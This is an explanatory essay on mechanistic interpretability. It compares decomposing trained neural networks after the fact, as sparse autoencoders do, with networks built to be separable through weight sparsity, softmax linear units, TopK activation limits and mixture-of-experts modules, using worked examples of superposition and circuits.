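# Building a neural network in separable parts versus decomposing it after training

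## What it means to divide a network into parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Training changes the settings slightly over many examples until the outputs are good. The designers choose the training procedure, but nobody decides what each setting is for, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one. Nobody can take in billions of settings at once, so researchers start by decomposing the network, which means dividing its computation into components that a person can study separately. They can build the components in during training, or they can train the network for performance alone and look for components afterwards.

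A neural network's weights are its settings, and they stay fixed once training ends. Given an input, the network multiplies it by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer after layer. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they differ from input to input. A neuron is one position in a layer, with one activation.

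Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any layer is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons between the attention heads, work on each token separately. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy loss scores these predictions by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a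 probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so a lower loss is better.

### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps, which apply equally to an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. In decomposition, researchers break the object into simpler parts. In description, they hypothesize what each part does, including what activates it and what effects it then has downstream. In validation, they test those hypotheses. If a test fails, either the description or the decomposition may be wrong, and researchers revise one or the other.

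A common test is ablation, which means removing a component, or holding it at a constant such as zero or its average value, and measuring the change in the output. If a component is active on German text and a researcher guesses that the model uses it to predict German words, ablating it should raise the loss on German text and barely change the loss on English text. Researchers also use ablation to check a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. They remove the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, then remove everything else to see whether it survives. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit rarely passes both tests while also being small. One reason is redundancy. If a network has several routes to the same result, cutting one may change very little, even if the model was using it.

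Description and validation both depend on how the network is first divided, since a true description of a badly chosen part is of little use. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions among researchers at several organisations, notes that a program that automatically labels neurons will produce unclear labels if each neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things.

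### Why neurons, heads and layers are poor units

A network already has obvious parts, such as its neurons. Early work concentrated on single neurons, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the individual nerve cell as the unit of the nervous system. This sometimes works. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in an image classifier that clearly detect curves, but they say such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

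Attention heads are no better as parts. Sharkey and colleagues note that they are also polysemantic, and that the pattern of which tokens a head attends to can mislead anyone who treats it as an explanation. A layer is too coarse to count as one part. There is also some evidence that single representations extend across several layers, in which case dividing the network between layers would split them.

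Another approach is to look for patterns of activity across many neurons. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. But it cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, and there is reason to think networks represent more features than that.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a very small model. It takes a list of feature strengths *x*, squeezes the list into fewer numbers with a weight matrix *W*, and tries to recover the original list with the same matrix transposed:

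*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction assigned to one feature, and *b* is a constant offset (the bias).

If a network's middle layer holds only two numbers, every activation is a point in a plane. The directions of three features cannot all be at right angles in a plane. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best the network can do is space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The network reads off a feature by taking the dot product of the point and that feature's direction. If each direction has length 1 and the bias is zero, a feature active at strength 1 contributes 1 to its own readout and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, to each of the others.

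| Features active at strength 1 | Readouts | After the ReLU | Correct strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

With one feature active, the errors are all negative, so the ReLU removes them and the output is exact. With two active, each lowers the other's readout by half, so the network outputs the wrong strength for both. With all three active, the directions cancel, and the point is the same as when no features are active.

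Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features coincide. Suppose that each feature is present with probability *p*, independently and always at strength 1, and that error is measured as squared error. The triangle's total expected error is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Giving two features an axis each and always guessing the average for the third has an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle has the lower error whenever *p* is below one third, and at *p* = 0.05 its error is about a twelfth of the alternative's. Superposition is therefore well suited to rare features.

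Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained such models. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a model trained on dense data kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear model, with no ReLU to reduce the errors, never kept more than two features. In another experiment, a network was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Once the features were sparse enough, it computed a useful approximation using neurons that each served several features, so superposition can affect computation as well as storage.

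If the two axes of the plane are two neurons and the first feature lies along the first axis, the other two features lie partly along that axis too, so the first neuron changes with all three. Ablating it removes the first feature and cuts the readout of each of the others, when active alone, from 1 to 0.75. A researcher who ablates this neuron to learn its function will correctly find that it affects three unrelated features.

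Superposition suggests a more hopeful view of such a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposes that the network is a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, similarly describes it as a compressed version of a hypothetical larger network in which each neuron stands for a single concept. On this view, the network does have proper parts, which are the neurons of the larger network.

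Researchers have not settled how far this picture holds for real language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which it treats as one possible cause. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The toy results are solid evidence that superposition can happen, but weaker evidence of how much of it a large model contains.

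### Two remedies

One remedy is to add a third neuron and train the network so that each feature gets its own neuron. The feature directions are then at right angles, and when two features are active, the three readings are 1, 1 and 0. Ablating a neuron removes one feature without affecting the others. Training does not necessarily produce this arrangement on its own. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues were able to remove superposition by penalizing the total size of the middle layer's activations, but this increased the loss. A pre-decomposed model is a network whose architecture or training objective imposes the division into parts.

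The other remedy leaves the two-neuron network as it is and fits three directions to its activations. If features are rare and we plot the activations for many inputs, most points that are not at the origin lie on one of three rays, 120 degrees apart. A method designed to account for every point with as few directions as possible can find these rays. This is a post-hoc decomposition, meaning that it is computed from an already trained model. For language models the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active directions from a large set.

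If the directions are known, a good decoder can recover strengths that the network's own readout gets wrong. When the first two features are active, the smallest non-negative strengths that produce the observed point are exactly 1, 1 and 0. A researcher can also ablate the first feature by subtracting its contribution from the point, which leaves the second at full strength. But no decoder can detect all three features at equal strength, because the point is the same as when none are active. The network also still outputs 0.5 for each of the first two features in the earlier example, so a decomposition that reports 1 and 1 is correct about the input but wrong about the network's output.

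### The choice between them

Both remedies become resource-intensive at the scale of a language model. Elhage and colleagues think that removing superposition is feasible but may greatly reduce performance. Many features are extremely rare (the researchers guess that some of their own names appear in well under one in a million tokens), and the rarer the features, the more of them fit into each neuron. A model without superposition might therefore need several times as many neurons to perform as well. The researchers add, however, that the real constraint is computation. If inactive neurons required none, most of the advantage of sharing neurons would disappear.

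The main advantage of fitting directions after training is that it does not harm the model, but it leaves the analyst with a harder task. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and a large model might require a thousand or more times as many directions as it has neurons. The directions are also one step removed from the neurons and heads that the model runs on. During training, interference between features pushes the model towards less superposition, but an analyst working afterwards cannot make use of that pressure. *Toy Models of Superposition* also allows for a hybrid approach, in which a change to the model makes the directions easier to find later without eliminating superposition.

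Machine learning had an earlier version of this debate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts and hospitals should use models people can understand directly, because a separate explanatory model can never be wholly faithful to a black box. If it were, she reasoned, nobody would need the black box. She also denied that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least on structured data with meaningful variables. However, the explanations she had in mind mostly imitated a model's outputs rather than decomposing its internals.

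In their review, Sharkey and colleagues make a case for each approach. In favor of decomposing a network after training, they note that sparse methods can find more directions than a layer has dimensions, which neither single neurons nor principal components can do. They also stress that networks solve problems in ways people do not anticipate. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. This is an argument for reverse engineering in general, but it is strongest against designs that fix each part's meaning in advance.

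The review's case for building the parts in starts with the drawbacks of post-hoc methods, which require a second round of training and produce parts that reproduce the original activations imperfectly. Training purely for performance and interpreting later may be the wrong strategy for anybody who wants a model that is both capable and understandable. The review lists several alternatives, including sparse activations, sparse weights and sparsely active experts. According to the review, many attempts up to early 2025 to encourage interpretable activations had fallen short on performance, and superposition had returned anyway. Barez and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They treat superposition as a design choice that architecture can constrain, and they judge that larger models can recover the accuracy lost to sparsity, though they concede that training with sparse weights is unstable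 and hard to scale.

Progress in each programme may also depend on the other. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a theory of how to divide trained networks into their natural parts could show how to train networks that are already divided, or "pre-carved". No such theory exists yet, and the available accounts of why networks generalise have not produced objects that interpretability researchers can easily use. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without superposition would be valuable for research even if it performed badly, because its known features could serve as a ground truth for studying superposition in ordinary models.

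## Training with few connections or few active units

The most direct way to build parts into a network is to force most of its weights or activations to be zero. Zeroing weights leaves each neuron with few connections, while zeroing activations leaves few neurons active on any one input. The number of nonzero weights or activations is called their L0. Neither constraint specifies in advance what a part should represent. The idea is that a network with few connections or active neurons has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

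### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The main study of sparse weights is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code generated by larger models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the small transformers have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token, which the researchers call channels.

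At each training step, the optimiser AdamW first updates every weight as usual, using running averages of the weight's recent gradients (a gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes). The training code then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the limit is two nonzero weights, a matrix holding 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can come back because the optimiser still updates it. If the next update only adds 0.6 to the third weight, that weight survives and the second becomes zero. Training therefore selects which connections to keep as well as adjusting their strengths.

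Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and steadily lower the number of weights allowed to be nonzero over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero by the end. They also tried a smoother method, penalizing the estimated number of nonzero weights, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

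They also limit activations, though less strictly, by keeping only the quarter of values with the largest magnitudes at each layer of neurons, inside the attention heads, and wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A table that adjusts the prediction according to the most recent token is the only component left fully dense. Its meaning is obvious, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

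Because the limit fixes the number of nonzero weights, the researchers can widen a model without adding connections. Widening lowered the loss and made the models more interpretable, as measured by their smaller circuits. Making a model of fixed width sparser also improved interpretability but raised the loss. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### Pruning to the smallest circuit

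Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the program created the variable as a set, or with `+=` if it created a string. Others involve nested brackets, or the colon that follows `while True` but not `return True`.

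For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one residual channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

The search leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains one extra number for each node. The node works normally when this number is positive and is frozen at its average activation over the training data when it is negative. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node it keeps. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, since a small change in the number usually changes nothing, so the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve. Afterwards they adjust how many nodes they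 keep until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct token. Because the result is sensitive to the search settings, they run 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task.

On average, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) with a similar pretraining loss. The ratio was about the same at every task loss tested. In the opposite test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network in place sharply reduced performance on the tasks.

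The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a part of the dense model. Pruning can only remove whole neurons and channels, which puts a dense model at a disadvantage if its features lie along other directions. However, neurons may be a better basis for features than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through those neurons.

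### How the model closes a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes strings and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, then outputs an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query.

In the training data, a string often starts directly after a parenthesis, and `("` and `('` are each a single token. From this token, neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals. The first is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened, and the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the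 head attends most to the opening quote and copies its value. The sign of that value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The researchers tested the simplifying assumption that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value across the whole training distribution raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's output altogether raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant therefore loses a little information but preserves most of what the head contributes.

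The circuit's four main components (two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. By comparison, a single neuron in a dense model with 2,048 channels has 2,048 incoming weights. Gao and colleagues think somebody could have found this circuit just by following the connections, without having the task in mind. The components may also have other uses, since the circuit doesn't use their other 32 edges. Only some of the nodes had exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution as in the task.

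### Counting brackets by taking an average

In the second task, the model must decide whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. An opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into one value that is high at every opening bracket. This head has queries close to zero and constant keys, so it attends equally to every token and outputs the average of the bracket signal over the whole context. By default, a head in layer 4 attends to a sink, a built-in alternative that adds nothing to the output. It attends elsewhere and promotes the double bracket only if the average is high enough.

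An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, but two in 80 tokens average 0.025, less than the 0.05 for one bracket in 20 tokens. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even without pruning. They also correctly predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

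The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability. I think this would be stronger evidence than any diagram if it held across many tasks, but there is only one such case so far, and a dense model could fail on long lists for some other reason. There is weaker evidence that the two kinds of model behave alike. Sparse and dense models largely predict the same tokens poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points.

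This circuit was also harder to isolate. Its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition if done carelessly. The 11 attention channels and 48 neurons they left out of the description have another 1,217 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could make much progress tracing the circuit without data from the task.

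A third circuit uses two attention heads in sequence to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The first copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable. The second later uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers chose these tasks because they looked simple.

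### Doubts about the circuits

Freezing a node at its average is a fairly forgiving test, because it removes any disturbance the node would cause along with the information it carries. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on unrelated text, which should do no harm if the node is really irrelevant. Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to satisfy, and they say their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. The pruned models were also often badly calibrated, so the researchers fitted a final scaling and shift to the outputs, but they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

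*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) replicated the main results, including the small circuits, but presented evidence that these circuits do not reflect the computations the model performs. Pruning could produce such circuits because it searches a very large number of possible subnetworks for one with a low task loss, and that subnetwork need not work in the same way as the full model.

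In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual nonzero weights from MLP layers, rather than circuits or tasks, to find out when each one matters. They set each weight to zero separately, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs to identify those places. They then tested the best program for each weight on new text.

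Suppose zeroing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it only where the program applies undoes 90% of that increase, and restoring it only where the program does not apply undoes 20%, the score is 0.8, the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the program applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes a program that applies everywhere. The strictest version of the test uses ten separate samples of new text and requires a weight to pass reliably on average.

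| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture and data | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison, since the others also differ in their training data. In that pair, sparse training raised the share of understandable weights about sixfold, but more than 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still failed the test. Weights with a large effect on the loss did somewhat better. About a quarter of them passed in the sparse models, and the dense models had very few such weights. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, so a weight can pass without being fully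 explained.

### The cost of irregular zeros

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so a chip that skips the zeros and processes the remaining weights one by one loses this advantage. Gao and colleagues put the throughput of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second for block multiplication and about 60 trillion for everything else. Another problem in training is that the optimiser keeps gradients and running averages for all the weights, including those that are currently zero.

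Better engineering could reduce some of the inefficiency. For example, many neurons stop activating during training. But the researchers regard the hardware problem as fundamental, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to route each weight to the right place. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way. So far they have been unable to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

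They hope instead to build a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, whose circuits might show researchers what to look for in larger models. They have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside he accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

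### Softmax linear units

Limits on activations are much cheaper, and researchers tried them earlier. In June 2022, many of the Anthropic researchers who soon afterwards wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* published their tests of a small change to the MLP layers of a transformer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

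where *x* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the larger inputs, and the function multiplies each input by its share. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays nearly the same, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). An input of (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The function thus favours concepts that have a neuron to themselves over concepts that are spread across several.

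Used alone, the new function made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The team then followed the function with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each one and divides by the list's standard deviation. With this addition, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size, up to 50 billion parameters.

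To measure interpretability, members of the team spent one or two minutes per neuron reading the texts that activated it most, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. In the one model where the team tested the extra LayerNorm separately, it produced about half of the improvement.

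The LayerNorm also undermined the purpose of the change. The softmax linear unit turns the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the concept on two neurons becomes much weaker. The LayerNorm then turns these into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which have the same length, so the rest of the network receives the second concept at full strength. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that part of the recovered performance came from superposition in small activations, which the LayerNorm had made possible again. They had examined the neurons before the LayerNorm, where those activations were easy to overlook.

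The team later came to doubt this measure. A neuron's strongest activations show whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active, and the team had hoped they would also indicate whether it has one meaning in general. Further experiments weakened that hope, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations. The improvement from 35% to 60% is therefore a real finding about strong activations, but poor evidence that the models contained less superposition.

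### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The obvious fix is to remove weak activations completely. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *K* largest activations in each MLP layer and sets the others to zero, so rescaling cannot bring them back. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and it was trained on simple children's stories. In the main version, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active on any token. The attention heads are standard.

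Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen neurons with an automated procedure called AutoInterp. A language model reads the texts on which a neuron is most active and writes a description. Using only that description, the model then predicts whether the neuron is active on each of 20 new examples. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score |
|---|---|---|
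| TopK, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the improvement comes from the limit on activations, not the number of neurons. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

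The earlier concern about strong activations still partly applies, because the test picks active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds, so weak responses count for less. One neuron responds most to the colon or dash just before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". Its weakest examples include ordinary uses of "that", "in" and "it". TopK removes activations that are small compared with those of other neurons on the same token, but an activation it keeps can still be small compared with the same neuron's activations on other tokens.

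Circuits in this model are small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", keeping 11 neurons and setting all the others to zero still gives the next word, "eat", 95% of its usual probability. Setting only those 11 to zero cuts the probability to a fifth of its usual value. Some of the 11 respond to the last few words of the prompt, some represent hunger or a named character, and some promote verbs. Across 16 prompts, the circuits that reached 95% had between 3 and 49 neurons, with a median of 12. One prompt needed more than 50, the most the search allowed.

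The second test gave less consistent results. For one prompt, 3 neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but without them the model still gave the word 90% of its usual probability, so it evidently had other ways to predict it. These circuits also explain less than those of Gao and colleagues, because each covers a single prompt instead of a whole task and leaves the attention heads unexplained.

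### What it costs to limit activations

To study the cost, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and different limits. Where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and *K* is the number allowed to be active, the loss approximately follows

*L* = 1.696 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015)

According to this formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The researchers see this as a way to build larger interpretable models.

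Going from no limit to 8 active neurons requires a larger increase in width than going from 64 to 8, as the model with 8,192 neurons only matched a dense model with 1,024. Choosing the 8 largest activations also requires computing all 8,192. Even if software then skipped every zero, the MLP layers would need about four times as many multiplications as those of the dense model with equal loss, though this is still far less computation than sparse weights require. Dead neurons also become a problem, making up 23% of the widest model with 8 active neurons. Finally, a formula fitted to five-layer models of children's stories may not hold for much larger models.

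The TopK model can also serve as a set of known parts for testing other methods. In one experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, while each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed parts of the body, verbs after "they", the word "again", and expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. The superposition hypothesis predicts these results, and the features here were learned from language rather than chosen by the experimenters. The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that ordinary language models acquired theirs this way.

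### Why the two constraints fail differently

Limiting how many neurons are active does not restrict the connections between them. In the TopK model, each layer's 8,192 neurons write to a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. A neuron in a later layer that reads one direction will also pick up a little of many others. Superposition is gone from the neurons but remains in the residual stream. This may not matter much on any single input, because only a few neurons are writing. But it makes it harder to describe how two neurons interact in general, because some weights between neurons reflect a real function and others, called interference weights, reflect only the overlap.

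Sparse weights deal with this problem directly. Leo Gao writes in his post that their big advantage is a guarantee that interactions will be few and free of interference weights. However, sparse weights do not guarantee that each node represents only one concept. Gao and colleagues found that in more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition within groups of nodes may be advantageous.

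Nodes can also carry information in how active they are. For example, the channel that carries the bracket signal takes different values outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. To see how common this is, the researchers replaced every node in a circuit with a two-level switch. This often worked, but the results were noisy, and it worked better in models with more nonzero weights, which also have larger circuits. If connections are very scarce, a model may have to use each one to carry more information, so having fewer connections does not always make each one easier to understand.

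The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. When a weight is exactly zero, nothing can pass through it, and any remaining complexity shows up as a larger circuit or a higher loss. Softmax linear units seemed to succeed on both loss and interpretability while superposition continued in activations that nobody was scoring. TopK prevents superposition from continuing in that way, but a good score for its neurons isn't evidence about the residual stream or the attention heads.

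The two constraints can work together. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped their weight-sparse models, but too much worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size. Sparser weights also allowed more nodes to be active at once before the features became polysemantic. They expect that using only some blocks of weights on each input, as mixture-of-experts models do, might similarly allow a model to have more nonzero weights in total.

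## Training separate modules and experts

Besides restricting single weights and neurons, a designer can group them by dividing a layer into modules and running only a few modules on each input. The usual version in language models is the mixture of experts (MoE). *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) lists Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini among the models that use it, mainly because it saves computation. The modules are obvious candidates for the parts of a decomposition, provided that each turns out to have its own function.

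### The router and the experts

In an ordinary transformer, one MLP processes every token at a given layer. An MoE layer replaces it with several MLPs (the experts) and a router, which gives every expert a score for the current token. Only the *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

*y* = Σ *α*ₑ *f*ₑ(*x*), summed over the *k* selected experts

Here *x* is the token's vector, *f*ₑ(*x*) is the output of expert *e*, and the weights *α*ₑ are the softmax of the selected scores. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and *k* is 2, the first two run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do not run, so the layer can store far more weights than it uses on any one token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) used as many as 2,048 experts in a translation model and listed typical contexts for a few of them.

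*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this mixture-of-experts layer is mathematically identical to a single wide MLP. The wide MLP contains the neurons of all the experts side by side, with each expert's neurons multiplied by that expert's weight and the neurons of unselected experts set to zero. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two running, at most 4,096 of the 16,384 neurons can be active. This resembles the TopK model of the previous section, except that the neurons switch on and off in blocks.

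Experts sometimes specialize in sensible parts of a task without being assigned them. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, stacked two layers of experts and trained them on handwritten digits in random positions. The experts in the first layer came to specialize by where the digit was, and those in the second by which digit it was. But Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, found that the original mixture-of-experts architecture and training method do not guarantee sensible specialization, and can fail badly even on simple images of digits and clothes.

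### Collapse and specialisation

One common failure is collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing. An expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. If one expert performs slightly better than the others early in training, the router may choose it more often, so it improves further while the others stagnate.

The standard remedy for uneven use of experts is a balancing penalty. For each expert, it multiplies the share of tokens the expert receives by the router's average probability for that expert. It then adds up these products and multiplies the total by the number of experts. With four experts, the result is 1 if they are used equally and 4 if one expert receives every token with probability 1. A router that assigned tokens at random would also score 1, so the penalty encourages even use of the experts but does not encourage them to specialize.

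In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) separated these two problems with synthetic tasks for which they knew the right division of labour. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers and a label that selects a rule, and each rule is a different weighted sum of the numbers, such as the first plus the second or the first minus the second. They wrote similar tasks for attention and for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each modular network had as many modules as rules, from 2 to 32, so that every rule could have its own module.

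The researchers trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds:

| Network | How it chooses modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has only one |
| Modular | Learned, from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular, label only | Learned, from the rule label alone |
| Ideal | Fixed in advance, one module per rule |

The collapse score is 1 − *Rp*, where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the least-used module's share of the activity. With four modules, the score is 0 if they all have equal shares, 0.6 if the least-used module has 10%, and 1 if some module never runs. One of the three measures of specialisation is 1 − *I*/log *R*, where *I* is the mutual information between rules and modules, or how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. It is 0 when every rule has its own module and 1 when rules and modules are unrelated. Random routing gets a perfect score for collapse but a very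 poor one for specialisation.

The ideal network did best in most of the comparisons and learned faster. Its advantage was large when there were many rules, but with only a few, a monolithic network often did about as well. The ordinary modular network usually beat the monolithic one by a small margin. It also showed collapse and poor specialisation, and both got worse as the number of rules grew. Hiding the numbers from the router helped only slightly, although the router then only had to learn to pair each label with a different module.

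These networks could represent the ideal solution, so the failure lay in training. Mittal and colleagues concluded that designers need to add further pressure towards specialisation. The degree of collapse may differ in current models, because the tasks were artificial and balancing penalties, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy, might reduce it. The distinction between using modules evenly and giving them distinct jobs still applies. Around the same time, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried brain-inspired modular training, which Yang and colleagues describe as a way to make recurrent networks anatomically modular, with related computations grouped together.

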